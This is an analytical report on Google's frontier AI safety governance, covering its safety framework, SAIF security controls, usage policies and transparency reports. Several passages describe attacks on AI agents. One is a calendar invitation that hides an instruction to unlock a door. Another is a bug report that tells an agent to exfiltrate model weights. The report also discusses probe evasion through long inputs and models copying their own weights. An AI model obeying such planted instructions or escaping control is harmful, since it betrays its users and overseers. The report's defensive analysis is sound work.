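On October 13, thirteen days after the first announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers with a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

The table lists the body responsible for each decision. For several decisions, the only public evidence of which body is responsible is Google's general description of its procedures.

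| Decision | What happened | Body responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Argon had reached a CCL | Google could not rule out the biological and cyber levels | Google's assessors, with evidence from outside testers |
| Whether staff could use it | Thousands were using it by September 30 | Not named; formal approval under the FSF depends on the use and the thresholds reached |
| Whether the remaining severe risk was acceptable | Google wrote safety cases and went ahead | The "appropriate governance function", which the FSF does not name |
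| Whether to release the model to defenders | Released September 30 | The Launch Review forum, under the February 2026 description |
| Whether to give the US government early access | Google did so voluntarily | Google; no particular body named |
| Whether to release the model widely | Released October 13 | The Launch Review forum, under the same description |
| Whether each product could use it | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers gained access | Application reviews and forums, under the same description |
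| Long-term advice on AGI | No decision on Argon attributed to it | The AGI Futures Council |

Google described the evidence on capabilities and safeguards in much more detail than the decisions based on it. An outside expert can dispute a jailbreak test or suggest a threat that Google overlooked, but would struggle to work out what changed between September 30, when Google was still strengthening the safeguards, and October 13, when it considered them ready for the public. The FSF permits reviewers to set a target for jailbreak resistance and wait until Argon meets it, or to weigh a modest improvement against the drawbacks of further delay, and they might have done either.

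## How the Secure AI Framework supplies the frontier framework's security

Refusals, monitoring and identity checks protect the public only while Google controls a model's weights. In the Frontier Safety Framework, Google recommends how strongly to guard a model's weights at each Critical Capability Level, and it relies on its common security infrastructure and the Secure AI Framework to guard them.

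### What SAIF contains

Google published SAIF on June 8, 2023. According to Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023), the company worried that businesses were adopting AI with security as an afterthought, as people had once done with social media. Google called SAIF a "conceptual framework" and drew on its practices for ordinary software, such as reviewing code and controlling which outside components go into a product.

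Google's *Why SAIF?* describes the Secure AI Framework as an "externalization" of the framework the company uses internally. The public version is guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI, and outsiders cannot see how closely it matches the internal one.

SAIF has six elements. Each is broad, but Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to applying them, and the original announcement include practical controls:

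1. **Extend existing security foundations to AI.** A company that already encrypts customer records can encrypt a model's weights too, and give the keys only to staff in certain roles.
2. **Extend detection and response.** Security staff monitor what goes into and comes out of a model, so that they notice unusual activity that may be an attack.
3. **Automate defenses.** An AI system can analyze a piece of malware and draft a rule for detecting it, which saves a human analyst hours of work. People still make the important decisions.
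4. **Use consistent controls across platforms.** Google builds protections into Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI applications, so that each team doesn't have to invent its own.
5. **Adapt controls through testing.** A "red team" of friendly hackers attacks the company's AI systems, and engineers use what it finds to improve the defenses.
6. **Consider AI risks in their business context.** A company keeps an inventory of its models and what it uses them for. A model that helps with medical decisions gets more protection than one that writes advertisements.

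The sixth element comes closest to the FSF because it makes the amount of protection depend on what could go wrong. But each organization sets its own tolerance for risk, and Google doesn't define a level of danger that requires stronger security.

### The risk map and AI agents

Google later added the *SAIF Risk Map*, which divides 15 risks among data, infrastructure, models and applications. It shows where each risk enters a system, where someone might notice it and where an organization can reduce it. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data. The damage may appear only when the finished model behaves strangely, but the best time to prevent it is before training, by cleaning the data and restricting who can change it.

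On October 6, 2025, Google extended the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to AI agents as SAIF 2.0. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) gives three principles: agents must have clearly defined human controllers, their powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe what the agents plan and do. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), published that May, discusses agent security at more length.

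Google's *Focus on Agents* concentrates on two risks, leaks of sensitive data and "rogue actions", which are actions an agent takes that its user did not intend. For example, an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can make an agent open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. Google recommends asking for the user's approval before such actions and keeping records of what agents do. It also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, so an agent that doesn't need access to the lock couldn't open the door.

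Google notes that accidental rogue actions are "sometimes known as misalignment", and gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong person named Mike. The FSF's misalignment threshold concerns a model that might undermine human control, so a company could have a misalignment problem in SAIF's sense every day without coming near that threshold.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

Other companies now help develop parts of SAIF. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced an industry forum to build on Google's framework. A year later, the coalition had more than 45 partner organizations, and its main sponsors included Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). Its working groups cover subjects such as AI risk governance and the secure design of agents.

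In September 2025, Google donated SAIF data, including the risk map, to the coalition, which plans to keep updating it. This gives companies a common vocabulary for AI security. The coalition has no role in the FSF, however, and Google can decide that a frontier model is secure enough without its agreement.

### How much security a dangerous model needs

Google uses a RAND scale for the FSF's security levels, which run from 1 to 5. Each level is meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the one below. In version 3.1, Google raised its recommendation for CBRN and cyber from level 2 to "2+", a level Google created.

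| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber | 2+ | States may want the model, but society can adapt and automate its defenses, and tighter security would slow innovation |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
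| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, though the weights alone would not provide the full benefit |
| Automation of AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon build far more capable systems |

The reasoning for CBRN is the weakest, because the thief and the attacker could be different people. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and put them online, where someone with few resources could download them.

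Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups to RAND's level 2. Google DeepMind suggests background checks, teams that look for insider threats and a security staff that hunts for intruders around the clock. RAND places insiders and cybercrime syndicates at level 3, so Google is trying to stop some of the same attackers without recommending everything in level 3. At level 3, Google would consider measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. At level 4, it might also isolate the weights and strengthen the data centers that hold them.

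SAIF has no comparable security levels. Google's *Controls* advises organizations to "minimize internal access" to weights, which one company might take to mean 50 people and another 5,000. An organization could follow SAIF carefully and still have too little security for a model that can automate AI research.

For AI research and misalignment, Google also has to consider that a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Google expects the same security measures to help, but concedes that RAND did not design its scale for this domain.

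### Stealing a model at the cyber CCL

A criminal group that took over a Google engineer's account could try to copy the weights of a model at the cyber CCL. Gemini 4 Argon, which may have reached that level, would be a realistic target.

According to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, the weights exist as temporary copies during training, as a stored version afterwards, and in the systems that run the model for users. Google's *Risks* lists three controls against this kind of theft. An inventory records where each copy is, access controls can keep the engineer's account away from weights the engineer doesn't need, and secure development tools leave the attackers fewer flaws to exploit. Grzelak, Olive and Pande, in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, add that Google watches for suspicious attempts to take its AI intellectual property and has red teams practice attacks, partly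 to test whether the staff on duty notice.

In SAIF, Google defines this theft mainly as copying a model's functions or taking intellectual property, though it also mentions security and privacy. The FSF focuses on the risk that the group could remove the safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities without limits. These two views could lead to different priorities. A competitor might pay more for an excellent video model than for a cheap model at the cyber CCL, but the cheap model would be much more dangerous if criminals had it.

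The table shows where Google addresses the main questions such a theft would raise.

| Question | Where Google answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where could someone steal the weights? | SAIF | From storage or from the systems that run the model |
| What makes theft harder? | SAIF | An inventory, access controls and secure tools |
| How might Google notice? | SAIF | Threat detection, tested by red teams |
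| Why is this model especially dangerous to lose? | FSF | It could add severe expected harm through cyberattacks |
| Which attackers should the security stop? | FSF | Insiders and well-funded groups other than states |
| Can Google keep developing the model with weak security? | FSF | Only if it judges the security adequate |
| Do Google's current controls reach level 2+? | Neither | No published test or result |
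| How many employees can reach the weights? | Neither | No published number or limit |
| What would Google do about a copy already in criminal hands? | Neither | SAIF recommends a general incident plan, and under the FSF Google may inform the authorities, but there is no specific plan for a stolen model |

Level 2+ security would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. Google acknowledges that a model at the cyber CCL "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but thinks the harm to innovation from higher security would likely outweigh the benefit. Google's actual security may be better, since the company says it may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

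A competitor might be able to copy a model without its weights, by sending it many thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. SAIF lists this as "model reverse engineering" and recommends controls on access to the application, such as limits on how many questions one customer can send. The FSF's security levels do not address it, because the weights never leave Google.

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that someone could deploy a malicious model on Google's Vertex AI platform and use it to steal other fine-tuned models. Google fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. The attack exposed customers' fine-tuned models and shows why Google wants to run untrusted material in isolation, but it is not evidence that anyone could have taken Gemini's own weights.

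### Whether anyone can match SAIF's controls to the levels

An outsider checking Google's security would need to know which SAIF controls are required for level 2+, 3 or 4, and how strictly they must be applied. No public document appears to provide this. Google's list of controls shows which risks each one reduces and which organizations should apply it. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) matches the controls to Google Cloud products, so a customer can find out which product blocks unauthorized data transfers. In Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, organizations report whether they have "robust access controls" on their models, but "robust" doesn't correspond to any level.

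The FSF's list of example measures for level 2+ comes closest to matching SAIF. Red teaming, threat hunting and checking training data for signs of tampering closely resemble SAIF controls, but insider-risk teams and background checks have no separate SAIF control. The FSF also says only that level 2+ "may include" these measures, so Google could omit some of them and still say it had reached that level.

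Google has reasons for leaving this open. It follows RAND's security goals rather than RAND's specific measures, which RAND cautioned are not a complete standard. A fixed list would become outdated, and a detailed account of the defenses could help attackers. But Google could let an independent auditor inspect its security and publish only the auditor's conclusion. The FSF mentions tests of Google's security infrastructure but does not promise an outside audit against the levels.

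### What "otherwise assess" permits

When a model reaches a CCL, the FSF allows further development and deployment if security meets the recommended level or if Google otherwise assesses "that the level of security applied is adequate". Google's main example of adequate security is protection at least as strong as that of other models with similar capabilities or risks.

For the model at the cyber CCL, Google could therefore accept security below 2+ because a competitor protects a similar model no better. The argument for this is good if the competitor's weights are already free to download, since guarding Google's copy would then prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker if the competitor keeps its weights secret but guards them badly, because criminals have no copy yet and poor security at two companies gives them two chances to get one. Google also doesn't explain how it would learn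 enough about a competitor's security to make the comparison.

The example begins with "e.g.", so Google may rely on other reasons too. It must still make a judgment, but the FSF does not require it to tell the public when it accepts security below the recommended level. Google recommends levels only for CCLs, so the only test for a model at a TCL is Google's own view of what is adequate. Other FSF clauses are flexible too, but this one directly weakens the link between a dangerous capability and a particular level of security.

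### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. This gives the attacker some influence over what the model does for someone else, but not access to the model's weights. Google can improve its defenses after such an attack, but it may never recover stolen weights.

SAIF covers prompt injection directly. Google recommends filtering what enters and leaves a model, and training and testing the model against hostile prompts. The agent controls limit the damage when an attack gets through. In Chrome, a classifier also checks every page the agent sees for hidden instructions.

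The FSF doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but it covers jailbreaks, which SAIF counts as one type, because a user who gets past a model's refusals may gain access to a dangerous capability. It also suggests processing untrusted inputs in isolated environments at level 2+. But a hidden instruction that makes an agent leak one person's email would fall far short of severe harm, so the FSF mostly leaves prompt injection to SAIF and product teams.

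Prompt injection could lead to weight theft. Suppose Google gives an agent access to the systems that store a frontier model and asks it to fix a software fault. If the agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions to copy the weights to an outside server, it might try to follow them. SAIF's limits on agent permissions could prevent this, and Google might treat the agent's work as a high-risk internal use under the FSF. Google usually handles prompt injection as a product security problem, so it would have to notice that this case also threatened the weights.

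## How product and usage policies differ from capability thresholds

People who want to misuse Gemini can usually try to do so through the app, without stealing the model's weights. The Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy governs what users may ask for and how they may use the answers. The policy guidelines for the Gemini app describe what the app should not produce. The Frontier Safety Framework applies to Google itself, and its requirements depend on what the model is capable of, regardless of what users ask it to do.

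### What users may not do

The Prohibited Use Policy dates from March 2023, and Google last changed it on December 17, 2024. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presents the revision as a simplification that adds no new policies and does not change enforcement. It cites the explicit bans on phishing and on intimate images made without consent as examples of clearer wording. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) had already banned phishing by name, as well as helping people to "commit any type of crime".

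The current version, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), applies in any Google product that refers to it. It has four groups of bans:

1. **Dangerous or illegal activities.** Users may not create or share content that relates to child sexual abuse, or that facilitates terrorism, self-harm, crime or intimate images made without consent. They may not violate other people's privacy or intellectual property, or track people without their consent. They also may not let AI make decisions that seriously harm someone's rights in fields such as hiring, healthcare or housing unless a human supervises.
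2. **Attacks on security.** This group covers spam, phishing, malware, disruption of anyone's services, and attempts to get around Google's safety filters.
3. **Sexually explicit, violent or hateful content.** Google includes harassment, bullying and incitement to violence here, as well as pornography.
4. **Deception.** The bans cover fraud, undisclosed impersonation, false claims of expertise in sensitive areas, misleading claims about elections or harmful health practices, and passing off AI content as entirely human work.

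Most of the bans on deception apply only if the user means to deceive. A novelist may have Gemini write a speech in a real senator's voice, but publishing the same speech as a genuine recording would violate the policy.

Google "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. These are at Google's discretion, so a student who loses an account has no right to an exception. The public benefit exception is also slightly looser than the balancing test in the AI Principles, which requires the benefits to outweigh the risks by a substantial margin. Under the exception, the benefits must be substantial but can outweigh the harms by only a narrow margin.

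### What the Gemini app should not produce

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* has no revision date, but Google had published guidelines of this kind by July 2024. The current ones cover six types of output:

1. **Threats to child safety:** sexual abuse material and anything else that exploits or sexualizes children.
2. **Dangerous activities:** instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and help with activities such as buying illegal drugs or building weapons.
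3. **Violence and gore:** shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional.
4. **Harmful factual inaccuracies:** errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, such as a false disaster alert.
5. **Harassment, incitement and discrimination:** calls to attack people, and statements that dehumanize a protected group.
6. **Sexually explicit material:** pornography and graphic depictions of sexual acts or sexual violence.

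Google considers context here too, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. The six categories are not a complete list. None covers elections, but Google said in 2024 that Gemini should not answer a question about whom to vote for in the US presidential election and should send the user to its search engine instead, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024).

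Google is stricter with users than with its own app. It tells users "do not", but only "aspires" to have Gemini avoid these outputs. It explains that a language model produces new and different responses each time, and that people can phrase requests in limitless ways. Google admits that Gemini may sometimes violate the guidelines, especially when a prompt is challenging. That describes the technology fairly, but it also means one bad answer doesn't show that Google has broken a promise.

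The user rules and the app guidelines overlap on subjects such as child abuse, self-harm and pornography, but each covers things the other leaves out. If a man asks the app whether he can take two medicines together and it wrongly says yes, he has done nothing wrong, but the answer violates the guideline on factual inaccuracies. If a fraudster asks for a polite email from a bank's security department, the request violates the Prohibited Use Policy, but the email may look harmless, and phishing is not in any of the app guidelines' six categories.

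### How Google detects and punishes violations

A separate help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains how the company enforces its user rules. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections. When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. Google may restrict the user's AI products or whole Google account after repeated violations. The user can appeal through a link in the notice.

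No comparable penalty applies when the app violates its own guidelines. Users can report a bad answer, and Google can adjust the model or its filters.

### Developers and cloud customers

Many people use Gemini through other companies' software. Developers can connect their programs to it through the Gemini API, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* requires users of the API to follow the Prohibited Use Policy. Google's trust and safety team automatically scans API traffic for content such as hate speech and harassment, and manually checks projects with a pattern of suspicious activity.

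Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on March 23, also require API developers to be at least 18. Developers may not use the API in an app that is aimed at people under 18 or that minors are likely to use. A homework helper for 14-year-olds would violate the terms, however carefully it was designed.

According to *Abuse monitoring* (2025), Google checks its cloud customers' use of generative AI against both the Prohibited Use Policy and the Acceptable Use Policy, which covers cloud services in general. An October 2025 version of the Acceptable Use Policy, since replaced, also required customers not to let their own users break the rules (Google, 2025). Under that version, a bank that built a chatbot on Gemini would have been responsible to Google for how the bank's customers used it.

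Cloud customers have more control over what Gemini produces than app users do. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains how customers can adjust the level at which some filters block a response. They cannot adjust the filter for prohibited content, which mostly catches child sexual abuse material. The filters block text without changing how the model behaves. A publisher of crime novels might loosen a filter that kept blocking murder scenes, and its writing tool could then produce passages that the Gemini app should not.

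The same model can have different output rules in different products. Its capability level is the same in all of them because Google measures it without safeguards.

### A request for exploit code

Suppose someone asks Gemini for working code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's appointment system.

If the user is a criminal, the request violates the bans on malware and on harming other people's services. But the user might be a member of the hospital's security staff who wants to prove the flaw is real so that the hospital will pay to fix it. Her purpose is to protect the service, and she could also cite the public benefit exception. She needs the same code as the criminal, and Google cannot tell from the request which of them is asking.

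The app guidelines are vague about this case. Under them, Gemini should not enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm, which could include an attack on a hospital. But all of Google's examples under that heading concern self-harm, drugs or weapons, and none of the six categories mentions hacking.

The FSF's thresholds apply to models, so no single request can cross one. Attack code for a well-known flaw adds little danger if anyone can already download it. A model that could repeatedly find new flaws in well-defended systems and write working attacks on them might reach the cyber CCL, and Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had done so. A request to Argon for attack code therefore tests safeguards that a safety case depends on, while the same request to a much weaker model would be an ordinary policy matter.

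### A request about a dangerous pathogen

Next, suppose a user asks for step-by-step help growing and spreading a deadly virus. The Prohibited Use Policy doesn't mention biological weapons by name, but several of its bans apply, including those on terrorism and violence. The app guidelines also state that Gemini should not produce guides for building weapons.

The FSF's CBRN thresholds depend on how much a model could actually help an attacker. A confident but useless answer to an attacker's request isn't evidence that the model has reached a threshold, but giving that answer still violates the app's guidelines.

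A model can also reach the CCL while refusing every such request, so refusals in the app are no evidence that it is below the threshold. Google tests for the underlying ability because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

Requests are often harder to judge than this one. A biology student may ask how the same virus enters human cells, and both policies allow Gemini to explain. But an attacker could split a dangerous project into fifty such questions, each suitable for an exam. A filter that checks one answer at a time would pass them all, so Google would have to look at the whole series to notice the pattern.

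### A plea from a distressed teenager

A 15-year-old who tells the Gemini app that he cannot cope and has nobody to talk to has not violated any user rule. If he then asked for ways to hurt himself, the answer could be content that "facilitates self-harm", which the Prohibited Use Policy bans. But restricting his account would be a bad response, because he is the person at risk.

The app guidelines matter much more here. Gemini should not give him instructions for suicide or self-harm, or medical information that conflicts with established evidence. Google separately applies stricter protections to users under 18. But the guidelines list only what the app should avoid, not what a good reply would contain, so a cold answer that changed the subject would comply with the guidelines in all six categories and could still leave him worse off.

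No FSF threshold covers this conversation. The closest threshold, for harmful manipulation, concerns people who misuse a model's persuasive abilities to cause large-scale harm. Nobody is misusing the model here, even if the boy comes to depend on it. The FSF would not require any safeguard for him, however capable the model was.

If he were using another company's companion app built on the Gemini API, the age rule would probably apply. The developer would be violating Google's terms if teenagers were likely to use the app.

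### When a usage policy becomes a frontier safeguard

Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google may need its ordinary enforcement work to guard against severe harm. The FSF's suggested safeguards include monitoring and account moderation, which Google already uses to enforce its Prohibited Use Policy. The Argon safety report lists "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement" among Google DeepMind's mitigations.

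The wording of the rules for users doesn't change when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). For example, the ban on malware is the same for a weak model and for one at the cyber CCL. But at the CCL, Google has a reason to enforce the ban much better, because the case for releasing the model may depend on that enforcement.

Restricting an account after several violations is often enough for ordinary abuse. If someone uses Gemini to write spam, Google can stop the next batch. But one complete answer about making a pathogen may be too many, because the user keeps the information after Google closes the account. To rely on account enforcement in a safety case, Google would have to show that it could detect the user before he collected the useful parts, and that he couldn't just open another account. Its general warning about "repeated violations" would not be enough, although the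 warning doesn't prevent Google from acting on the first one.

The exceptions for education, art and research also become riskier when a model reaches a CCL. Anyone can claim to be a student or a novelist, and a false claim does little harm if the model can give only general information. At a CCL, a persuasive false claim could get someone real help with an attack, so Google would need to narrow the exceptions or check who the user is.

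Google can also use what it learns from enforcement to assess risk. Under the FSF, reviewers may consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and may accept weaker safeguards if the number is low. This is sensible if Google detects most attempts, but if it misses most of them, reviewers could relax safeguards because of a low number that reflects poor monitoring.

### Trusted access and the Fairwind Program

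Strict safeguards would give a hospital's security employee the same refusal as a criminal. Google addresses this problem through trusted access, which lets people it has vetted do things it restricts for everyone else. It launched a trusted access program for cybersecurity, the Fairwind Program, on September 2, 2026.

An organization that wants to join applies through its Google Cloud account team. Google then checks its security history and record of ethical operations. Members must identify each user individually and protect logins with phishing-resistant authentication. They may not share or resell access.

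Google DeepMind's rules for the program allow members to carry out certain "dual-use" tasks, which can help both attackers and defenders, but only for defense or academic research. These tasks include authorized attack simulations, malware analysis, and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). If the hospital were a member, its employee could ask for exploit code to test the hospital's own appointment system, but she could not use the code on another hospital's system without permission.

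In effect, this is a version of the public benefit exception that Google grants in advance to an organization it knows, on conditions it has set. The conditions matter most for Argon, which members received without its usual cyber safeguards, as Riley reported.

The program's weak point is that Google checks the partner organizations but lets them choose the users. If each of the 650 or so partners gave access to 20 employees, about 13,000 people would have it, and one dishonest person might be enough to cause serious harm. Individual logins would help investigators find that person afterwards but might not stop the attack.

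Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and telecommunications networks, and large technology platforms. That choice makes sense because one repair to widely used software can protect millions of people. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing software flaws, but only with publicly available models.

The Argon report lists only one program, Fairwind, under trusted access. A vaccine laboratory might also have good reasons to ask questions that Gemini refuses to answer, but the report lists no equivalent program for biologists.

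### Evidence on how well the policies work

Google's help page on enforcement gives no figures for violations, account restrictions or successful appeals, so outsiders cannot work out what share of misuse Google catches or how often it punishes innocent users. Google publishes safety results for its models, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). These can show how a model responds to harmful prompts, but not whether Google finds the people who send them.

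There is better evidence on one detection method, the activation probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind researchers' work on probes for requests that could help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as the model processes a request and estimates whether the request is harmful. It needs little extra computation because the model has already calculated those numbers.

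The researchers found that existing probes work less well when inputs go from short to long, so an attacker could hide a malicious request in thousands of lines of ordinary code. The team designed new probes and tested them on conversations with several turns, on known jailbreaks, and against testers who adapted their attacks to the defense. This is more demanding than testing on a fixed list of bad prompts, because real attackers also change their approach when something fails. But the tests cover only hacking, so they are weak evidence about how the probes would handle requests for help with a pathogen.

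Serious attackers are rare, so even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless requests. Suppose people send Gemini 100 million requests in a day and 1,000 of them are serious attempts at hacking. A detector that caught 95% of those attempts and wrongly flagged only one harmless request in a thousand would flag 950 attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

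Google could block every flagged answer immediately, because doing so would wrongly block only about one harmless request in a thousand. It could not reasonably suspend every flagged user, but it could have reviewers investigate accounts that kept triggering the detector. For the most dangerous requests, the block would matter more than a suspension, because without it the user might have the answer before reviewers reached the account.

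## What the annual Responsible AI Progress Reports disclose

Neither Google's help pages nor its two latest annual reports on responsible AI show how often the company catches people misusing Gemini. Google (2025) told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that it has published a report every year since 2019. The reports explain fairly clearly how Google organizes its safety work, but they give outsiders few facts to judge how well that work is going.

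### How the reports changed

Google first wrote the reports as accounts of how it applied its AI Principles, and it called the 2021 and 2022 editions "AI Principles Progress Update". By February 2025 the title was "Responsible AI Progress Report", and Google had arranged the contents around a voluntary scheme from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The NIST scheme has four parts:

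- **Govern:** set policies, launch requirements and reviews by senior staff.
- **Map:** work out which risks a model or product could create.
- **Measure:** test for those risks, before and after launch.
- **Manage:** reduce them, for example with filters, gradual releases and monitoring.

Google illustrated these with case studies. Under "map", it described how it prepared to release AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. It consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology and national security, compared the model with tools scientists already had, and sent the assessment to a council of senior staff. AlphaFold very probably falls outside the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), so without this case study a reader might assume that nobody had checked it for biological risks. But Google did not report which dangers the experts saw, or whether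 their advice changed the release.

In February 2026 Google replaced the four parts with seven: research, policies and frameworks, testing, mitigation, launch review and reporting, monitoring and enforcement, and governance forums. The new parts cover mostly the same topics, with more on AI agents and on which internal bodies approve a release. Because the report no longer follows the NIST scheme, it is harder to compare with the previous one or with reports from other companies that use the scheme.

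Four of the 2026 report's 16 pages are about the benefits of AI, such as flood warnings and screening for eye disease. In the foreword, Google says its flood forecasts reach 700 million people, but the case study gives a figure of more than 2 billion. Google does not explain the difference, though the two numbers may measure different things.

### An audit of the two latest reports

The table checks both reports for seven kinds of information that an outsider would need to assess Google's safety work.

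| Information | February 2025 report | February 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews held | Not given | Not given |
| Launches delayed or refused | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Evaluation results | General statements about the Gemma models; no scores | General statements about Gemini 3; no scores |
| FSF thresholds reached | Not given | Not given |
| Incidents | No list or total | No list or total |
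| Outside assessors named | None for Google's frontier models | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode; early access for the UK AI Security Institute |
| Adherence to the FSF | Short description of the FSF | Description of the FSF, and a statement that outside testing confirms adherence |

Google used to publish some totals for reviews under its old system. It may have stopped counting because it now routinely reviews every launch, which would make the total less informative. The number of launches it refused would still be informative, but neither report includes it.

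The case studies don't fill this gap, since they all cover products that Google launched. For example, Google tested NotebookLM, a research assistant, with its own staff, then had 50 outside testers keep diaries, and then opened a waiting list in the United States before expanding to more than 200 countries and territories. That is a sensible way to release a product, but a case in which Google stopped a launch because of what testers found would be better evidence that it acts on what it learns.

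The most prominent safety figure in the 2026 report is the more than 350 red-teaming exercises that Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed in 2025. The previous report gave a total of over 150, apparently for the team's whole history up to then. If so, the team completed more than twice as many exercises in 2025 as in all earlier years combined.

This is a real increase in activity, but Google doesn't define an exercise, so one could take an afternoon or a month. It also doesn't report how many flaws the team found, how serious they were or how many it fixed. The team looks mostly at harmful content, including threats to child safety, so the figure is weak evidence about the severe risks the FSF covers.

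Google is equally vague about test results. In 2025 it described the results for its Gemma models as "within acceptable thresholds", without giving the thresholds. In 2026 it called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and claimed gains in resisting prompt injection, protecting against cyber misuse and reducing sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The report does not show how many more attacks Gemini 3 resisted than the previous model.

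Some claims are easier to check, such as the 2025 report's list of certificates for Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anyone can ask who issued a certificate and what it covers. But the standard requires an orderly system for managing AI risks, and a company with one could still release a dangerous model.

The clearest improvement in 2026 was that Google named outside testers. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that the company had not named the model's outside testers. He argued that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic account. Google named three in the annual report about three months later. The delay matters because people deciding whether to trust a new model need this information at release.

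Google also overstates what these tests can establish. It writes that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in the FSF. A tester can find out whether a model helps with hacking or can be jailbroken, but adherence to the FSF also depends on whether Google wrote a safety case when it needed one, who accepted it, and whether security around the weights was adequate. A tester with access to the model alone could not check any of this, and Google does not describe giving the testers anything more.

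Google can reasonably leave detailed evaluation results and FSF thresholds to other documents, since an overview that repeated them for every model would be unreadable. But reviews, refusals and incidents concern the whole company and make most sense as yearly totals, so an annual report is the natural place for them.

### The other places to look

Google publishes three other kinds of document with safety information.

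Google researchers proposed the model card in 2019, and the company compares it to a nutrition label. The researchers wanted developers to describe the training data and report results separately for different groups of people, so that readers could see if, for example, a face-detection model with a good average result worked badly for one group. Google's recent cards focus more on a model's intended uses, limitations and safety.

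The annual report can omit important information that a model card discloses. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, dated February 19, 2026, includes the cyber alert described in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Google's annual report came out the same month and does not mention any model reaching a threshold.

A frontier safety report covers one model's severe risks in much more depth. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the FSF's four risk domains and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages. It has separate passages on independent testing for each kind of misuse, and sets out the key assumptions behind Google DeepMind's assessment of whether the model could escape human control. Those assumptions are especially useful to critics, who can accept every test result and still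 dispute the conclusion if an assumption is wrong.

But these long reports are rare. Google DeepMind says it publishes full results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. In July 2026 its page listed only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro, although the company had released several newer models by then. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it apparently published only the summary, even though the model had reached an alert threshold.

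The OECD submission is about the company rather than a model. In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD monitors how companies apply it by asking them all the same questions. Google's answers, dated April 22, 2025, fill 28 pages. Incomplete answers are easier to spot in a fixed questionnaire than in an annual report because the company doesn't choose the subjects.

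Google has disclosed some information elsewhere that its annual reports omit. It said that decisions by Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council informed releases at the time. It also described how outside groups, including a government body, had tested Gemini 1.5. The groups designed their own methods, and some worked on the tests full-time while others spent one or two days a week. These details help readers judge how thorough the testing was, though Google did not name the groups.

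Google's answers on incidents were less detailed. The OECD asked whether Google reports incidents publicly, and Google said it had done so on its blog and on a status page for its cloud services. Its one example from the blog was a May 2024 post about AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search engine. When asked whether it keeps records of how it deals with incidents, Google said yes and repeated, almost word for word, a passage about its "mature incident management" from its 2025 annual report. Much of the submission repeats that report, so the two documents shouldn't count as separate evidence for the same claim.

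### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the February 2025 report, Google said it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports. On March 25, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model so far, without a model card or technical report.

Fortune reporters asked about the missing documents. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before releasing it, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three public commitments that Google appeared to have broken:

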